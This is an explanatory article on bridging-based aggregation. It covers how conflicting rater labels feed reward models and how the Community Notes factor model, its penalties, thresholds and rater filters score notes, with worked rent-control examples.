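# Bridging-based aggregation: using the Community Notes algorithm to combine labels from raters who disagree

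## Why raters' labels conflict and how they are usually combined

Bridging-based aggregation combines many people's judgments of the same thing into one verdict. It gives a lot of weight to approval from people who usually disagree with one another and little to approval from people who usually agree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) through which volunteers attach short explanatory notes to posts. Companies that train AI models also collect conflicting judgments from many people and need a single answer.

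A *rater* is a person who judges an *item*, such as a note on X or a response from an AI model. The *aggregation rule* combines the raters' judgments into a *label*, which is a single verdict or score for the item. A *faction* is a group of raters who tend to judge items similarly.

### From ratings to a reward model

After its first round of training, a language model continues text, but not necessarily in a way that helps the person asking. Developers shape its answers largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show a rater a prompt with two responses and ask which is better, or they ask for a separate score for each response. In MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, four raters compare each pair and may call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5.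 Developers then reduce the judgments of each pair to one label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes majority vote as the standard way to do this.

The labels train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

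P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels on thousands of pairs as closely as possible. The model can then score responses that no rater has seen. Finally, the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This step cannot recover information that the aggregation rule discarded when it made the labels.

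### Mistakes and differences of value

Raters often disagree, so combining their labels into one can discard a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

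Some labels conflict because a rater made a mistake. One HelpSteer2 prompt is a request for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, which is a number whose powers run through the whole group. One response gives the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. A rater who liked that response missed the error and would presumably lower the score once somebody pointed it out.

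Raters can also disagree because their values differ. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other listed some ways. Two raters can read both responses carefully, know the same facts about dogs, and still choose differently because they disagree about what people may do to animals.

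Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while differing tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44%. Overall, they attributed more than three quarters of the disagreements to individual preference or to prompts that could be read in two ways. Sorting the cases required judgment, and three of the authors who did it separately agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). The results also show that much of the conflict in ordinary training data is about length and layout, and less of it is about morals and politics.

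Majority voting works well when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and the raters err independently. Then the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three and 90% on a panel of nine. The French mathematician Condorcet made this argument in 1785, and it is the strongest one for majority labels. It assumes that there is a right answer and that raters' mistakes are independent. When raters disagree because they hold different values, a larger panel only gives a more precise estimate of how common each view is among the people the developer recruits.

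### What counting heads does with a faction

Three aggregation rules are common. *Majority vote* gives an item the label that more than half the raters chose. A *supermajority* rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds or 84%. The *mean rating* converts each rater's judgment to a number and averages the numbers.

Suppose ten raters judge answers to the question "Should a city cap rents?" Seven belong to a faction that favours caps and three to a faction that opposes them. Each rater marks each answer as helpful (1) or not helpful (0).

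| Answer | Approvals among the 7 | Approvals among the 3 | Mean rating | Majority label | Reaches 84%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for caps | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | Helpful | No |
| Argues against caps | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | Not helpful | No |
| Sets out the evidence on both sides | 5 | 2 | 0.7 | Helpful | No |

The one-sided answer for caps and the answer that sets out both sides receive the same label and the same mean, although the first pleased nobody in the smaller faction and the second pleased about two thirds of each. If the panel instead had three raters for caps and seven against, all judging as before, the answer for caps would drop to 0.3 and the answer against caps would rise to 0.7. The even-handed answer stays near 0.7 on either panel, but neither rule scores it higher for that.

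A finer scale does not help much. If the seven raters score an answer 4 out of 5 and the three score it 1, the strong dislike of the three lowers the mean to 3.1, which is still above the midpoint.

A supermajority rule stops the seven from getting their way with this panel, but it also blocks the even-handed answer. The result still depends on how many raters are on each side. Against three opponents, a faction needs sixteen members to reach 84% by itself, which is not many on a website where anyone can recruit friends.

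### What the reward model makes of a split

Suppose ten raters compare two responses and split seven to three. A majority label records a win for the favoured response, exactly as it would if all ten had agreed. A developer can keep more of the information by feeding in all ten judgments separately. For that pair alone, the best-fitting lead is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. But a single number per response can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a strong one that seven people hold against three. Either way, a language model trained to raise its score moves towards the response the seven preferred.

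In work first circulated in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score such pairs. They trained several models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, some on majority labels and some on every individual judgment, and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. Even the models trained on every judgment gave split pairs score gaps much like those for pairs where raters agreed. One model, trained to predict the aggregated 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when no rater had rejected the majority's choice. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called ties. Skywork-Reward, a much larger reward model and among the best available at the time, gave its favoured response an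 average 76% chance of winning even on MultiPref pairs that most raters had called ties.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that learns from every rater and predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. Its AUROC for distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on was 0.16 higher than a standard reward model's (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This makes it useful for finding contested items, but an aggregation rule is still needed to decide what label they should get.

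### Community Notes and the 84% rule

Community Notes has had to decide how to combine raters' labels for every note since it began. According to X, contributors can leave a note on any post, and the note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it as helpful. Contributors are users who have signed up to write and rate notes, and X's staff cannot edit what they write. X has since let AI systems write notes too, though humans still rate them, as the builder of one such system recounts in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*.

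Raters can label a note "Helpful", "Somewhat helpful" or "Not helpful". Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and changes to "Currently Rated Helpful" or "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if the ratings support either verdict. Only notes with the status "Currently Rated Helpful" appear under the post for everyone. In the pilot, a note needed at least five ratings before it could leave "Needs More Ratings". A note that splits the factions can keep that status, an outcome that a plain majority vote does not offer.

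In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues date the idea to around the end of 2019. Professional fact-checkers often took days over a claim, could cover only a few, and lacked the trust of many of the people they hoped to reach. Twitter opened a pilot under the name Birdwatch on 25 January 2021, with 500 participants on the first day and between 1,000 and 10,000 for a long time after. The pilot began with a much cruder rule than the later algorithm, counting a note as valid if 84% of its ratings were helpful. The stakes were low because notes did not yet appear on posts, and people had to visit a separate site to read them.

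Outside researchers soon pointed out that a group acting together could push a note over such a threshold. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the algorithm that replaced the threshold, acknowledges this. Twitter increased the risk, for good reasons, by publishing the code and the ratings. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the work on the algorithm, says in the interview that with everything in the open "you can't just naively add up the votes".

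Even without coordination, the raters of a note were not a representative sample. Wojcik and colleagues report that people who followed a tweet's author were significantly more likely to rate notes on that author's tweets. They also cite research in which contributors tended to seek out content from the other political side. Each note's raters therefore had their own accidental balance of factions, and the rent example shows how that affects a head count. A large group might also approve a misleading note that fitted its members' existing beliefs.

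After 45 weeks the pilot had 15,368 notes and about 160,000 ratings from 7,544 raters, enough for the team to test alternatives on real data. Baxter recalls spending a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by links from other well-linked pages. The rule that did best in the team's tests favours a note when people who disagreed on earlier notes both rate it helpful. It uses only the ratings, not raters' declared party or ideology. The team was testing its own work, and Baxter concedes that such rules are hard to evaluate. The new algorithm was in place before the notes opened to all US users in October 2022.

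### The name, and the other platforms

Aviv Ovadya, who studies how platforms and algorithms affect division, introduced the term bridging-based ranking in a 2022 white paper, which listed Birdwatch as an example. Twitter's team was developing and releasing its algorithm at about the same time. In 2023, Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea to bridging systems in general. Wojcik and colleagues call a ranking method bridging if it rewards behaviour that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics. Ranking by engagement, the usual practice on social media, instead promotes whatever draws the most clicks and replies.

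Other large platforms have followed. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta told its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions, that it first built the system on X's open-source algorithm, though its raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful". In September 2026 it began tests in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. Users there can sign up to write and rate notes, but the public cannot yet see any and the fact-checking programme continues, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta reports more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes in the United States. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*,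 points out that this comes to 0.036 notes per contributor.

TikTok opened a US pilot of Footnotes, its version of Community Notes, for writing and rating in July 2025, when nearly 80,000 users had qualified as contributors. *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (Presser, 2025) describes the system as bridging-based. TikTok took the idea from X but planned its own algorithm and kept its fact-checkers, as Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reported. YouTube has also run a US pilot with a bridging-based algorithm. According to YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos*, outside evaluators who also assess YouTube's search results were to rate the notes first, and YouTube planned to have contributors rate them later too.

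## How the factor model scores a note

Community Notes starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty because most raters never see most notes. A "Helpful" rating enters the table as 1, "Somewhat helpful" as 0.5, and "Not helpful" as 0. The algorithm then uses matrix factorization to look for two numbers per rater and two per note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. One of each note's two numbers is its score.

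### The prediction

For rater u and note n, the predicted rating is

r̂(u,n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The term μ is the general level of ratings, which is the same for everyone. The rater intercept i_u measures leniency, so it is positive for someone who marks more notes helpful than others do. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement in the ratings. Their product raises the prediction when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The item intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and Community Notes uses it as the note's score.

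Suppose μ is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5. A rater of ordinary leniency (i_u = 0) with a factor of 0.8 gets a predicted rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9. The prediction is 0.1 for a rater with a factor of −0.8 and 0.5 for one with a factor of zero. Each note is a straight line on a graph of predicted ratings against raters' factors, with the note's factor as the slope and μ + i_n as the height at zero. The score therefore describes how a rater in the middle would receive the note, and a note can divide raters sharply without changing the line's height at zero.

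The sign of a factor does not identify a particular political camp, because multiplying every factor by −1 leaves all the products unchanged (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*).

Recommender systems used this equation long before Birdwatch did. They use the product f_u·f_n to find items that match each user's taste. Wojcik and colleagues use it to remove taste from a note's score, which is then the same for everyone. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) treats the note's factor as a measure of how polarized its ratings are. X gives each rater and each note a single factor, so the model can represent only one dimension of disagreement.

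### The loss and its penalties

The pilot's table was very sparse. The median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight. Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings. The model still has to estimate 20,699 numbers, one for every six ratings. With so little data per number, a model trained only to match the ratings will fit a lot of noise.

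The 2022 algorithm therefore minimizes a loss that adds penalties to the squared errors:

Σ [ (r − r̂)² + 0.15·(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03·(f_u² + f_n²) ],

where the sum runs over all observed ratings r. The squared difference between r and r̂ is the prediction error. The remaining terms are the regularization, which makes large values costly unless they reduce the errors enough to pay for themselves. Intercepts carry a penalty of 0.15, five times the 0.03 on factors.

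A computer minimizes the loss by gradient descent. It starts from rough guesses and repeatedly adjusts every number in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation takes little enough computing power that outsiders can repeat it with the code and data that Community Notes publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted a two-factor version with the same penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 to 212.9 million ratings in about three hours on a single graphics processor.

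Goyal and colleagues explain that a penalty of this kind is equivalent to assuming beforehand that each number comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. A heavier penalty means a narrower distribution. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the assumed spread of the factors is √5, or about 2.2, times that of the intercepts. This builds in the assumption that notes differ more in which side they appeal to than in how good they are.

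Papers give two versions of the loss. The 2022 paper puts the penalties inside the sum over ratings, so a note with 100 ratings is penalized 100 times. Andreou and Sirivianos apply the penalty once per note and once per rater, which they say matches X's public code, and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does the same. In the 2022 version, the penalty shrinks scores by the same proportion however many people rate a note. If the penalty applies once per note, scores shrink more for notes with few ratings, but a penalty weight of 0.15 has little effect. When a note's raters balance out, it lowers the score by about 3% with five ratings and by 0.15% with 100.

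### Why the penalties favour a factional explanation

Suppose seven people with a factor of +1 have rated a note, and all of them approve. It could be a good note that anyone would like, or one that appeals to their side. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, because no one from the other side has rated the note.

The penalties determine how the model divides the approval between the intercept and the factor. If μ stays at 0.2 and the rater intercepts stay at zero, each rating has 0.8 of approval left to explain. Explaining an amount x through the intercept adds a penalty of 0.15x², while explaining it through the factor adds 0.03x². The total penalty is smallest when the factor explains five times as much as the intercept, so the note gets a factor of 0.65 and a score of only 0.13. If intercepts had the same light penalty as factors, the approval would divide equally and the score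 would be 0.39.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they cared more about keeping bad notes off posts than about publishing every good one. They write that a high intercept requires a note to "be rated helpful by raters with a diversity of factor vectors".

This protection depends on how far the raters are from zero. When raters share a factor f, the part of their approval that goes to the factor is 5f² times the part that goes to the intercept. That is five times as much at f = 1, but only 1.25 times as much at f = 0.5. Seven unanimous approvals produce a score of 0.33 at f = 0.5 and 0.41 at f = 0.4. Factors of this size are common. When Alimohammadi and colleagues re-estimated the model on X's data from 2022 and 2023, raters in the smaller of the two main groups had an average distance from zero of 0.52 in the earlier months and 0.41 in the later ones.

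The penalty affects new raters most. It keeps a rater's factor near zero until there are enough ratings to move it, so a newcomer with strong partisan views looks neutral at first. If seven raters with factors of exactly zero all approved a note, it would score 0.70. Goyal and colleagues describe this effect of the penalty as both a strength and a vulnerability. Without the penalty, estimates for occasional raters would mostly reflect noise, but with it, the algorithm can misclassify raters with few ratings as moderates.

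### The thresholds

In 2022, a note became "Currently Rated Helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40 and "Currently Rated Not Helpful" if it was at most −0.08. Notes in between stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Alimohammadi and colleagues still give 0.40 as the upper threshold but put the lower one at −0.05, and warn that the production system's details have changed over time.

X has added conditions beyond the thresholds. Andreou and Sirivianos list a requirement that a published note's factor be between −0.5 and 0.5, along with filters on whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) adds a second way for a note to get the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful", which applies when raters on both sides mostly reject it.

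The intercept still largely determines whether a note is published. Andreou and Sirivianos compared intercepts from their own one-factor fit with X's actual decisions. The intercept separated published notes from rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which is nearly perfect, while the note's factor alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. However, this comparison left out the notes between those two extremes, and the intercept's AUROC fell to 0.880 when they compared published notes with all the others. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so this result does not test whether 0.40 is the right threshold.

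A threshold of 0.40 makes sense only with the penalties that X chose it for. The 2022 loss penalizes μ at every rating, which keeps μ well below the average rating. Goyal and colleagues do not penalize μ, and their fit to ratings from 2024 gave a μ of 0.585. With that μ, a note would need a predicted rating of 0.985 from a neutral rater of ordinary leniency to score 0.40.

### Ten raters and five notes

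The rent-control panel shows how the calculation treats a lopsided set of raters. The ratings are invented for this example, and the arithmetic applies the 2022 loss to them. Seven raters favour rent caps and have a factor of +1. Three oppose caps and have a factor of −1. As before, μ is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and the penalties apply at every rating. All these values are fixed, so only the note's intercept and factor need to be calculated.

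Let y be the part of a rating that μ and the rater's intercept do not explain. Here y is 0.8 for an approval and −0.2 for a rejection. The loss is lowest where its derivatives with respect to i_n and f_n are both zero. Dividing by the number of ratings gives two equations:

(1 + 0.15)·i_n + mean(f_u)·f_n = mean(y)

mean(f_u)·i_n + (mean(f_u²) + 0.03)·f_n = mean(f_u·y)

Goyal and colleagues derive the same pair for the version with one penalty per note and prove that the solution is unique. On this panel, mean(f_u) is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and mean(f_u²) is 1.

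Note A argues for caps. All seven supporters of caps approve of it and all three opponents reject it. Then mean(y) is (7 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2)/10 = 0.5. Multiplying by the factors turns the three rejections into positive contributions, so mean(f_u·y) is (7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2)/10 = 0.62. The equations become

1.15·i_n + 0.4·f_n = 0.5

0.4·i_n + 1.03·f_n = 0.62

and their solution is

i_n = (0.5 × 1.03 − 0.4 × 0.62) / (1.15 × 1.03 − 0.4²) = 0.267 / 1.0245 ≈ 0.26,

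with a factor of 0.50.

Note B sets out the evidence on both sides and wins over five of the seven and two of the three. It also has seven approvals, so mean(y) is again 0.5. But now mean(f_u·y) is only 0.22, because the approvals hardly follow the factional line. The equations become

1.15·i_n + 0.4·f_n = 0.5

0.4·i_n + 1.03·f_n = 0.22

and their solution is

i_n = (0.5 × 1.03 − 0.4 × 0.22) / 1.0245 = 0.427 / 1.0245 ≈ 0.42,

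with a factor of 0.05. Both notes have 70% approval, but only Note B reaches the threshold of 0.40.

The table adds three more notes. Note C argues against caps, Note D is a weaker attempt at balance, and Note E pleases every supporter of caps and one opponent.

| Note | Approvals among the 7 | Approvals among the 3 | Total approval | Intercept (score) | Factor | Reaches 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
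| A | 7 | 0 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.50 | No |
| B | 5 | 2 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0 | 3 | 30% | 0.25 | −0.47 | No |
| D | 4 | 2 | 60% | 0.36 | −0.02 | No |
| E | 7 | 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes, barely |

Note D has one fewer approval than Note A but a clearly higher score. The two one-sided notes, A and C, have almost the same score (0.26 and 0.25), although A has 70% approval and C has 30%. If the panel had three supporters of caps and seven opponents, Notes A and C would swap scores. Note A's approval would fall from 70% to 30%, but its score would fall only from 0.26 to 0.25.

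This happens because an approval from the smaller faction raises a note's score more. Solving the equations for a general set of ratings shows that a rating's weight in the intercept is proportional to 1.03 − 0.4·f_u. On this panel, each approval adds 0.061 to the score if it comes from the seven raters in the larger faction and 0.140 if it comes from the three in the smaller one. Note D therefore gains more from two approvals by the smaller faction than it loses from three missing approvals by the larger one.

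Goyal and colleagues' claim that the standard algorithm gives every rater equal influence on a note's score holds if the note's factor stays fixed while the intercept changes. In their formula, the score is then the sum of the ratings, after subtracting the level, leniency and factional terms, divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty. But changing one rating also changes the best estimate of the note's factor, and their full solution includes a term for this overlap. The overlap favours the smaller faction and is zero when the raters' factors sum to zero.

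Oddly, rejections from opponents can raise Note A's score. With only the seven approvals from supporters, the score is 0.13. After three opponents reject the note, it rises to 0.26. The rejections provide evidence of how steep the note's line is, so the line's height in the middle no longer depends on the penalties alone. The score is still far below 0.40, so the note would not be published.

### What happens on a balanced panel

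Now suppose the raters' factors average zero, as they do when equal numbers come from two factions at +1 and −1. The term with mean(f_u) drops out of the first equation, which leaves

i_n = (mean rating − μ − mean i_u) / (1 + 0.15).

This formula does not measure polarization. If all of one faction and 40% of the other approve of one note, and 70% of each faction approve of a second, both notes have a mean rating of 0.7 and score (0.7 − 0.2)/1.15 ≈ 0.43. Only their factors differ, at 0.29 for the first and 0 for the second. A rule that scored notes by their approval in the less favourable faction would give the first note 40% and the second 70%.

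The formula corrects for differences in how many raters each faction has. When two factions are at equal distances from zero, the score depends almost entirely on the unweighted average of their approval rates. Note A, with rates of 100% and 0%, scores 0.26 on the panel of seven and three and would score the same on a balanced panel. Note B scores 0.42 and would score 0.43 on a balanced panel. This stability is an improvement on a head count, but the formula does not require approval from each side.

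With these values, a note passes when the two factions' approval rates average at least 66%. If one faction is unanimous, 32% of the other is enough, which is why Note E passes with only one supporter from the other faction. A note reaches the lower threshold of −0.08 when the average falls to about 11%. Between 11% and 66%, a note stays at "Needs More Ratings".

A note needs some approval from the other faction because no faction's approval can exceed 100%, so the average can't reach 66% if the other faction gives none. The limits of the rating scale also help explain why the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts in the pilot tended to have factors near zero, as Wojcik and colleagues observed. When a note's average approval is close to 100% or 0%, the factions' approval rates can't differ by much.

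Even this minimum can disappear if the factions are at different distances from zero. Six mild supporters at +0.5 and three firm opponents at −1 also average zero. If all six approve and all three reject, the mean rating is 0.67 and the score is 0.41, so the note would pass on its intercept without any approval from the other side. X's separate limit of 0.5 on a note's factor would stop this note, whose factor is 0.63, but not the note with 100% and 40% approval, whose factor is 0.29.

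Descriptions of the algorithm often overstate how much agreement between factions a note needs to pass. Andreou and Sirivianos write that the threshold ensures sufficiently high predicted ratings from raters in both camps, and Goyal and colleagues write that a note scores highly only when raters with very different factors agree that it is helpful. These descriptions fit a one-sided note like Note A, but not the note with 100% and 40% approval, which passes even though the model predicts a rating of 0.93 from one faction and 0.34 from the other.

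### What joint estimation could change

The example holds the raters' values fixed, while the real algorithm estimates values for raters and notes together. Fixing the raters' values is a reasonable approximation for a single note, because most raters have judged many other notes. In some of their experiments, Goyal and colleagues also keep the raters' values from an earlier fit and recalculate only the notes' values. Estimating both together is harder because the model multiplies two sets of unknowns. This makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

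The rater intercepts would probably not average zero. The 2022 loss puts the same penalty on μ, i_u and i_n, so the total penalty is smallest when the general level of approval is divided equally among them. The average rating in the pilot data was about 0.6. If we ignore the factors, each term would come out near 0.6/3.15 ≈ 0.19. That is close to the 0.2 assumed for μ, but the typical rater intercept would also be about 0.19. Every score in the table would then fall by about 0.16, and neither Note B nor Note E would pass. The differences between the notes would stay the same.

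On a balanced panel, a note would now need about 84% average approval to pass, which matches the pilot's old threshold only by coincidence. A note approved by all of one faction would need approval from 68% of the other, instead of 32%. This much stricter test would also stop the note that six mild supporters approved and three firm opponents rejected. But the formula still ignores polarization, so a note approved by 100% of one side and 68% of the other scores the same as one approved by 84% of each.

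The ratings alone don't determine where zero lies on the line of disagreement, so a joint fit must also set that point. Lowering every rater's factor by 0.4 and raising every note's intercept by 0.4 times that note's factor leaves every prediction unchanged. On the rent panel, this shift moves the supporters to +0.6 and the opponents to −1.4, so the panel's factors average zero. If the calculation is repeated with those factors, and with rater intercepts at zero again, Notes A and B both score 0.43, so the even-handed note loses its advantage and the result is again a head count.

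Only the penalties determine which of these equivalent solutions the model reaches. The penalty on raters' factors is lowest when zero is at the average rater, and so nearer the larger faction. The penalty on note intercepts is lowest when notes that lean one way score no higher overall than notes that lean the other way. The model places zero at a compromise between the two. In the re-estimated data of Alimohammadi and colleagues, 63% of raters were in the larger group and 36% in the smaller one after October 2022. If zero were at the average rater of a population split 63 to 37, with the factions still two units apart, Note A would score 0.37 and Note B 0.43. The model would still correct for a lopsided panel, but most of the gap between the two notes would disappear.

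X re-estimates all these values as new ratings come in, so a note's score can also change on a day when nobody rates it. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the larger group had 58% of raters before October 2022, and that the factors of raters in the smaller group moved closer to zero afterwards. After such a shift, an old note still has the same ratings, but its raters' factors have changed, and so has the intercept that best fits those ratings.

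## Which raters count and when a score is trusted

The core model uses every rating it is given, so Community Notes has to decide whose ratings to include and how much evidence a score needs before a note appears on a post. The 2022 algorithm handled this by fitting the model twice and filtering raters in between.

### Two fits with a filter between them

Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. They then fitted the model to the remaining ratings and used the ordinary thresholds to give each note a provisional verdict.

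The algorithm then counted how many of each rater's "valid ratings" matched the notes' provisional verdicts. A rating was valid only if the note came out as helpful or not helpful and the rating was among the note's first five, made within its first 48 hours. These limits made it harder to copy other raters, because a note had no verdict before its fifth rating and Twitter published ratings 48 hours late. Twitter later widened the definition to include any rating made before the note's first published verdict.

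Raters stayed in the calculation if they had at least one valid rating and at least 66% of their valid ratings matched, so two matches out of three were enough. Raters who always rated too late, or who rated only notes that never received a verdict, had no valid ratings and were therefore excluded, even if they had judged carefully.

Raters did not have to write notes, but those who did faced another test once any of their notes had five ratings. They needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for every unhelpful one, and their notes' intercepts had to average at least 0.05.

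Together these filters removed about half the raters and half the ratings. The second fit used the remaining ratings, applied the same thresholds and produced final scores for 5,787 notes, down from 7,088. That is a lot of data to discard from such a sparse table, but discarding it fits the team's stated preference for missing some good notes over publishing bad ones.

### Checks on the score itself

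X has changed the rules many times since 2022. Community Notes keeps its documentation and code in a public repository. It updates the documentation there before it updates the guide on its website, and adds new code whenever it deploys a change to the scorer. The documentation has described four checks that go beyond the 2022 sequence.

One check measures how much a score depends on who happened to rate the note. The algorithm adds ratings from imaginary raters with extreme values and records how far the note's intercept moves. In the rent-control panel, Note B, the even-handed one, scored 0.42 with ten ratings. One more "Not helpful" from a rater with a factor of −1 would lower its score to 0.35, enough to reverse the verdict, and one more "Helpful" from the same rater would raise it to 0.46. If 100 people had rated the note in the same proportions, the extra "Not helpful" would lower the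 score only to 0.41, so a single rater could not reverse the verdict.

Another check uses the reasons raters can give for their ratings. If several raters make the same complaint, the note needs a higher score to appear. This helps when most raters on both sides miss that a source doesn't support the note, because rejections from the few who notice would hardly move the average.

The algorithm also sets separate conditions for raters with positive factors and raters with negative factors. For example, requiring at least 50% approval on each side would stop a note with 100% approval on one side and 40% on the other, which can pass if only the intercept is used.

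The last of the four compares a note's result with ratings from users X invites at random. Ordinary raters choose which notes to rate, so an author's followers are overrepresented among a note's raters. Random invitations remove this source of bias, although people can still ignore the invitations.

### Matching a verdict that raters helped to make

The 66% filter is circular because it keeps raters whose ratings match the verdicts often enough, and those verdicts come from a fit that includes their own ratings and those of people like them. If most raters are careful, the filter removes careless ones. But it compares each raw rating with the verdict without first subtracting the part explained by faction, so it can also remove raters for being on the less common side.

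Suppose two factions of equal size each approve every note that leans their own way and 40% of the notes that lean the other way. On the balanced panel described earlier, with rater intercepts at zero, all these notes score 0.43 and pass. If two thirds of the notes lean towards the first faction, its members match the verdict 80% of the time on average, and members of the second faction match it 60% of the time. The typical member of the second faction therefore fails the 66% test, although both factions are equally partisan. Most raters have few valid ratings, so luck would decide many cases, but the second faction would still lose more members. The raters who remained would tend to have approved more of the other side's notes, so the second fit would overstate agreement.

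Since September 2022, a contributor's Rating Impact score has gone up when a rating agrees with the note's final status and down when it disagrees, which gives contributors a personal reason to match that status. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers lose that ability if at least three of their five most recent notes end up as "Not Helpful".

Alimohammadi and colleagues investigated whether the rule changed how people rate. They ran X's published code on the ratings available in each week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. The smaller group's shrinking share of raters and its drift towards zero, described above, come from this comparison. New arrivals alone could explain the drift, so the researchers also compared people who had joined before October with people who joined in the following three months.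 The earlier members moved further towards the larger group's side, by an average of 0.053 on the factor scale. Newcomers are an imperfect comparison because their factors also move as the penalty's effect on them weakens.

A second test followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the cutoff. The rank correlation between the factional term f_u·f_n and their actual ratings fell from 0.79 before October to 0.53 afterward, so knowing which side the rater and the note were on became less useful for predicting the rating. People may have started to rate with the expected verdict in mind, but the correlation could also have fallen because the notes became less political.

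Before the rule, about 6% of posts that received notes got one that reached "Helpful", whether or not the subject was controversial. Afterwards, 12.6% of those on controversial subjects did, compared with 19.9% of the others. Controversial notes also made up a smaller share of the ratings from raters in the smaller group, falling by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other raters.

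Community Notes also relaxed its definition of "Helpful" around that date, which could have benefited uncontroversial notes more. Notes opened to all US users in October 2022, bringing in new raters and a much larger audience. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of subjects descriptive and say that it does not identify the mechanism. The results are consistent with people conforming to protect their standing, but that effect can't be separated from the effects of the wider launch because the timing overlaps.

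Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on these dates. They model each rating as a weighted average of the rater's real opinion and the verdict the rater expects, with more weight on the expected verdict when a note is controversial. The estimated note scores approach the true ones as raters and notes increase, provided everyone reports honestly. When raters lean towards the expected verdict, some scores settle on the wrong value however much data is added.

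The algorithm also misestimates raters' positions. For example, if the estimated factor is 80% of the true factor plus a shift of 0.1 towards the majority, a minority rater whose true factor is −0.1 gets an estimate of +0.02 and appears to belong to the majority. The algorithm would then no longer count approval from such raters as approval from the other side.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

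To stop rewarding agreement, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings. They first fit the usual model and calculate each rater's residuals, the differences between the rater's actual ratings and the model's predictions. They then refit the model, weighting each rater by one divided by their average squared residual. A rater whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 gets a weight of 25, and one whose ratings typically differ by 0.4 gets 6.25. Raters can consistently disagree with the majority and keep their influence, provided that the model can predict their disagreement.

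The weights have a standard statistical justification. If raters report honestly and differ only in how noisy their ratings are, this rule gives the most precise note scores of any set of fixed weights when there are many raters and notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested it on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024 by predicting each week's ratings from earlier data. The average error was 5.7% lower than with the standard model, and the median error was 28% lower. The median probably improved more because the weights make the model fit predictable raters very closely but improve the fit less for other raters. They write that whether the rule would also make people rate more honestly is a separate question.

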